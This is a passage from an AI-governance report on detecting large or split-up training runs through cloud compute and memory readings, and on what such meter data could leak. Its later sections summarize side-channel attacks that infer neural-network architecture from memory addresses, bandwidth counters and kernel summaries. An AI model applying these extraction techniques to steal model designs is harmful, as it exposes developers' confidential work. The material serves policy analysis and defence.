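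An upper limit on model size gives a lower limit on the number of training tokens. If all 6 × 10²⁴ operations went into training this model, it was trained on at least 2.1 trillion tokens without recomputation, or 1.6 trillion with full recomputation. A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size would have been trained on more.

The check works in only one direction. Training a 480-billion-parameter model on 2.1 trillion tokens takes about as many operations as training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion, and the smaller model could fill the same memory with activations. The regulator couldn't tell the two runs apart. The difference matters little for a compute threshold, because the operation count is about the same, but it would matter for a rule that considers the number of parameters, as the European Commission's criteria do.

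### A detection method with no memory threshold

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect large training runs that a developer has split into smaller pieces. Seferis and Fist call this splitting "compute structuring", by analogy with breaking up bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. Their method uses data that cloud companies mostly already collect, and it sets no threshold for memory.

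An initial algorithm classifies each workload. If the customer declares a workload as training, the algorithm labels it as training. Otherwise, it compares three quantities with thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. A workload that meets all three thresholds counts as training, one that meets only some counts as potential training, and one that meets none counts as non-training. Seferis and Fist deliberately accept more false alarms to miss fewer training runs.

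They suggest 10²⁴ as the threshold for total operations when the legal limit is 10²⁶, because several smaller workloads might belong to one run. They would set the speed threshold low enough that a frontier run below it would take at least three or four years. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that is roughly 10¹⁸ operations a second. The example cluster has a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and could reach 10²⁴ operations in less than six days, so the algorithm would flag it as at least potential training even if the regulator had no memory readings.

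Seferis and Fist include memory allocation among the quantities that cloud companies can estimate, but don't explain why they leave it out of the algorithm. They argue that disguising a workload with fake activity can only add to it, and can't reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that training needs. They probably left memory out because its occupancy has no such fixed minimum on each chip, since sharding, offloading and recomputation all reduce it in ordinary training. A threshold low enough to catch every large run would therefore also flag many other workloads.

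A further algorithm adds up the operations of a customer's workloads if they run one after another, or if they run in parallel and exchange more data than a set threshold. Seferis and Fist derive the threshold by multiplying the size of frontier models by the expected number of gradient updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For example, the 16-bit gradients of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes. Sending them 100,000 times would move 80 petabytes, so a threshold a thousand times lower would be 80 terabytes.

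A size estimate could in principle help set this threshold for a particular customer, but memory gives only an upper limit on size. A threshold based on that limit would be too high, and the algorithm could miss a smaller model. A declared size would be more useful, and memory could be used to check whether it was plausible.

Memory readings could also help with the initial classification. Rahman and Tajdari point out that Seferis and Fist's result depends on classifying the work on each machine, and their own classifier uses memory readings as one of its signals.

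### What the readings would disclose

Companies have reason to worry about sharing memory data. Research on side channels (unintended leaks of information through a chip's physical behavior) shows that detailed memory records can expose a neural network's design.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) summarizes an attack on a custom accelerator whose memory was fully encrypted. The attacker saw only which addresses the chip read and wrote, and when. Each layer of an image-recognition network writes its output to memory, and the next layer then reads it, so a write followed by a read at the same address marks the boundary between two layers. Data that the chip reads but never writes is probably weights. The sizes of these blocks give equations for each layer's dimensions, and timing rules out some of the solutions.

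Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, did something similar by monitoring an Nvidia GPU's memory bus and PCIe link. The GPU can split a single layer into many kernels, and they misidentified about 30% of these when they considered each separately. They reduced the errors with a method from speech recognition that interprets an unclear part of a sequence from what surrounds it. Knowing the network's structure raised the success rate of targeted attacks on its outputs from at most 25.5% to 75.9%.

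Both attacks used memory addresses, which a simple byte counter doesn't record. But Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* that byte counts can be enough if an attacker reads them often. They read a counter 250,000 times a second while a small accelerator ran six image-recognition networks. When they already knew where each layer began and ended, they identified its type 95.3% of the time, compared with about 83% from its duration alone. They detected only 73.9% of the layer boundaries. Keeping memory traffic at a constant rate defeated the attack but slowed the networks by about 15% on average.

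How much private information a traffic meter reveals therefore depends mostly on how often it reports. A daily total would show how busy the chips were, which could reveal demand for a company's products or a long interruption in training, but it wouldn't show the order or size of the layers. More frequent readings could show more about the layers. By a rough calculation, one layer of Llama 3 405B takes about 16 milliseconds to process 8,192 tokens in the forward pass on Meta's layout. Following the phases of a training step would take a reading about every 2.5 milliseconds, which could capture each layer six times. The readings that would best identify training might therefore also let someone count the model's layers.

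Peak occupancy reveals much less. One figure per chip per day could show that a company had started a new run or changed its layout, but models of very different sizes can produce the same figure, which makes it both safe to share and weak evidence of size.

Averaging doesn't always protect a model, though. *InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) used summaries of ten runs to identify, with close to 100% accuracy, which of 90 known networks a GPU was running. Most of the information came from the names and durations of the kernels in those summaries. In a test on 60 of the networks, removing the memory-related kernel data lowered the accuracy of six of the seven classifiers by at most 1%. A regulator who wants to protect developers' designs should therefore be more careful about collecting kernel names than about collecting daily byte totals.

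Heim and colleagues warn that some metadata could reveal details of a cloud customer's data. Sending the readings to a government would add risks. O'Gara and colleagues note that leaks could help rivals copy a breakthrough, and even the fear of leaks could push developers to move faster. They also cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s American proposal to build government access into telephones, which failed partly because of privacy objections.

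O'Gara and colleagues suggest disclosing as little as possible and, where practical, enforcing rules on the chip itself. For example, a chip could carry a license for a fixed number of operations or memory transfers and slow down or stop when it reached the limit. The regulator wouldn't need to see how the company used its allowance. But a limit on memory transfers would affect companies very unevenly, because decoding moves far more data per operation than training does.

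The declaration that a regulator needs to interpret the readings is probably more sensitive than the readings. A daily peak of 60 gigabytes reveals little about a model, but the declaration would include its total and active parameter counts, number formats, layout and training tokens. Developers often keep these details secret, so the regulator would have to protect the declaration at least as carefully as the meter data.
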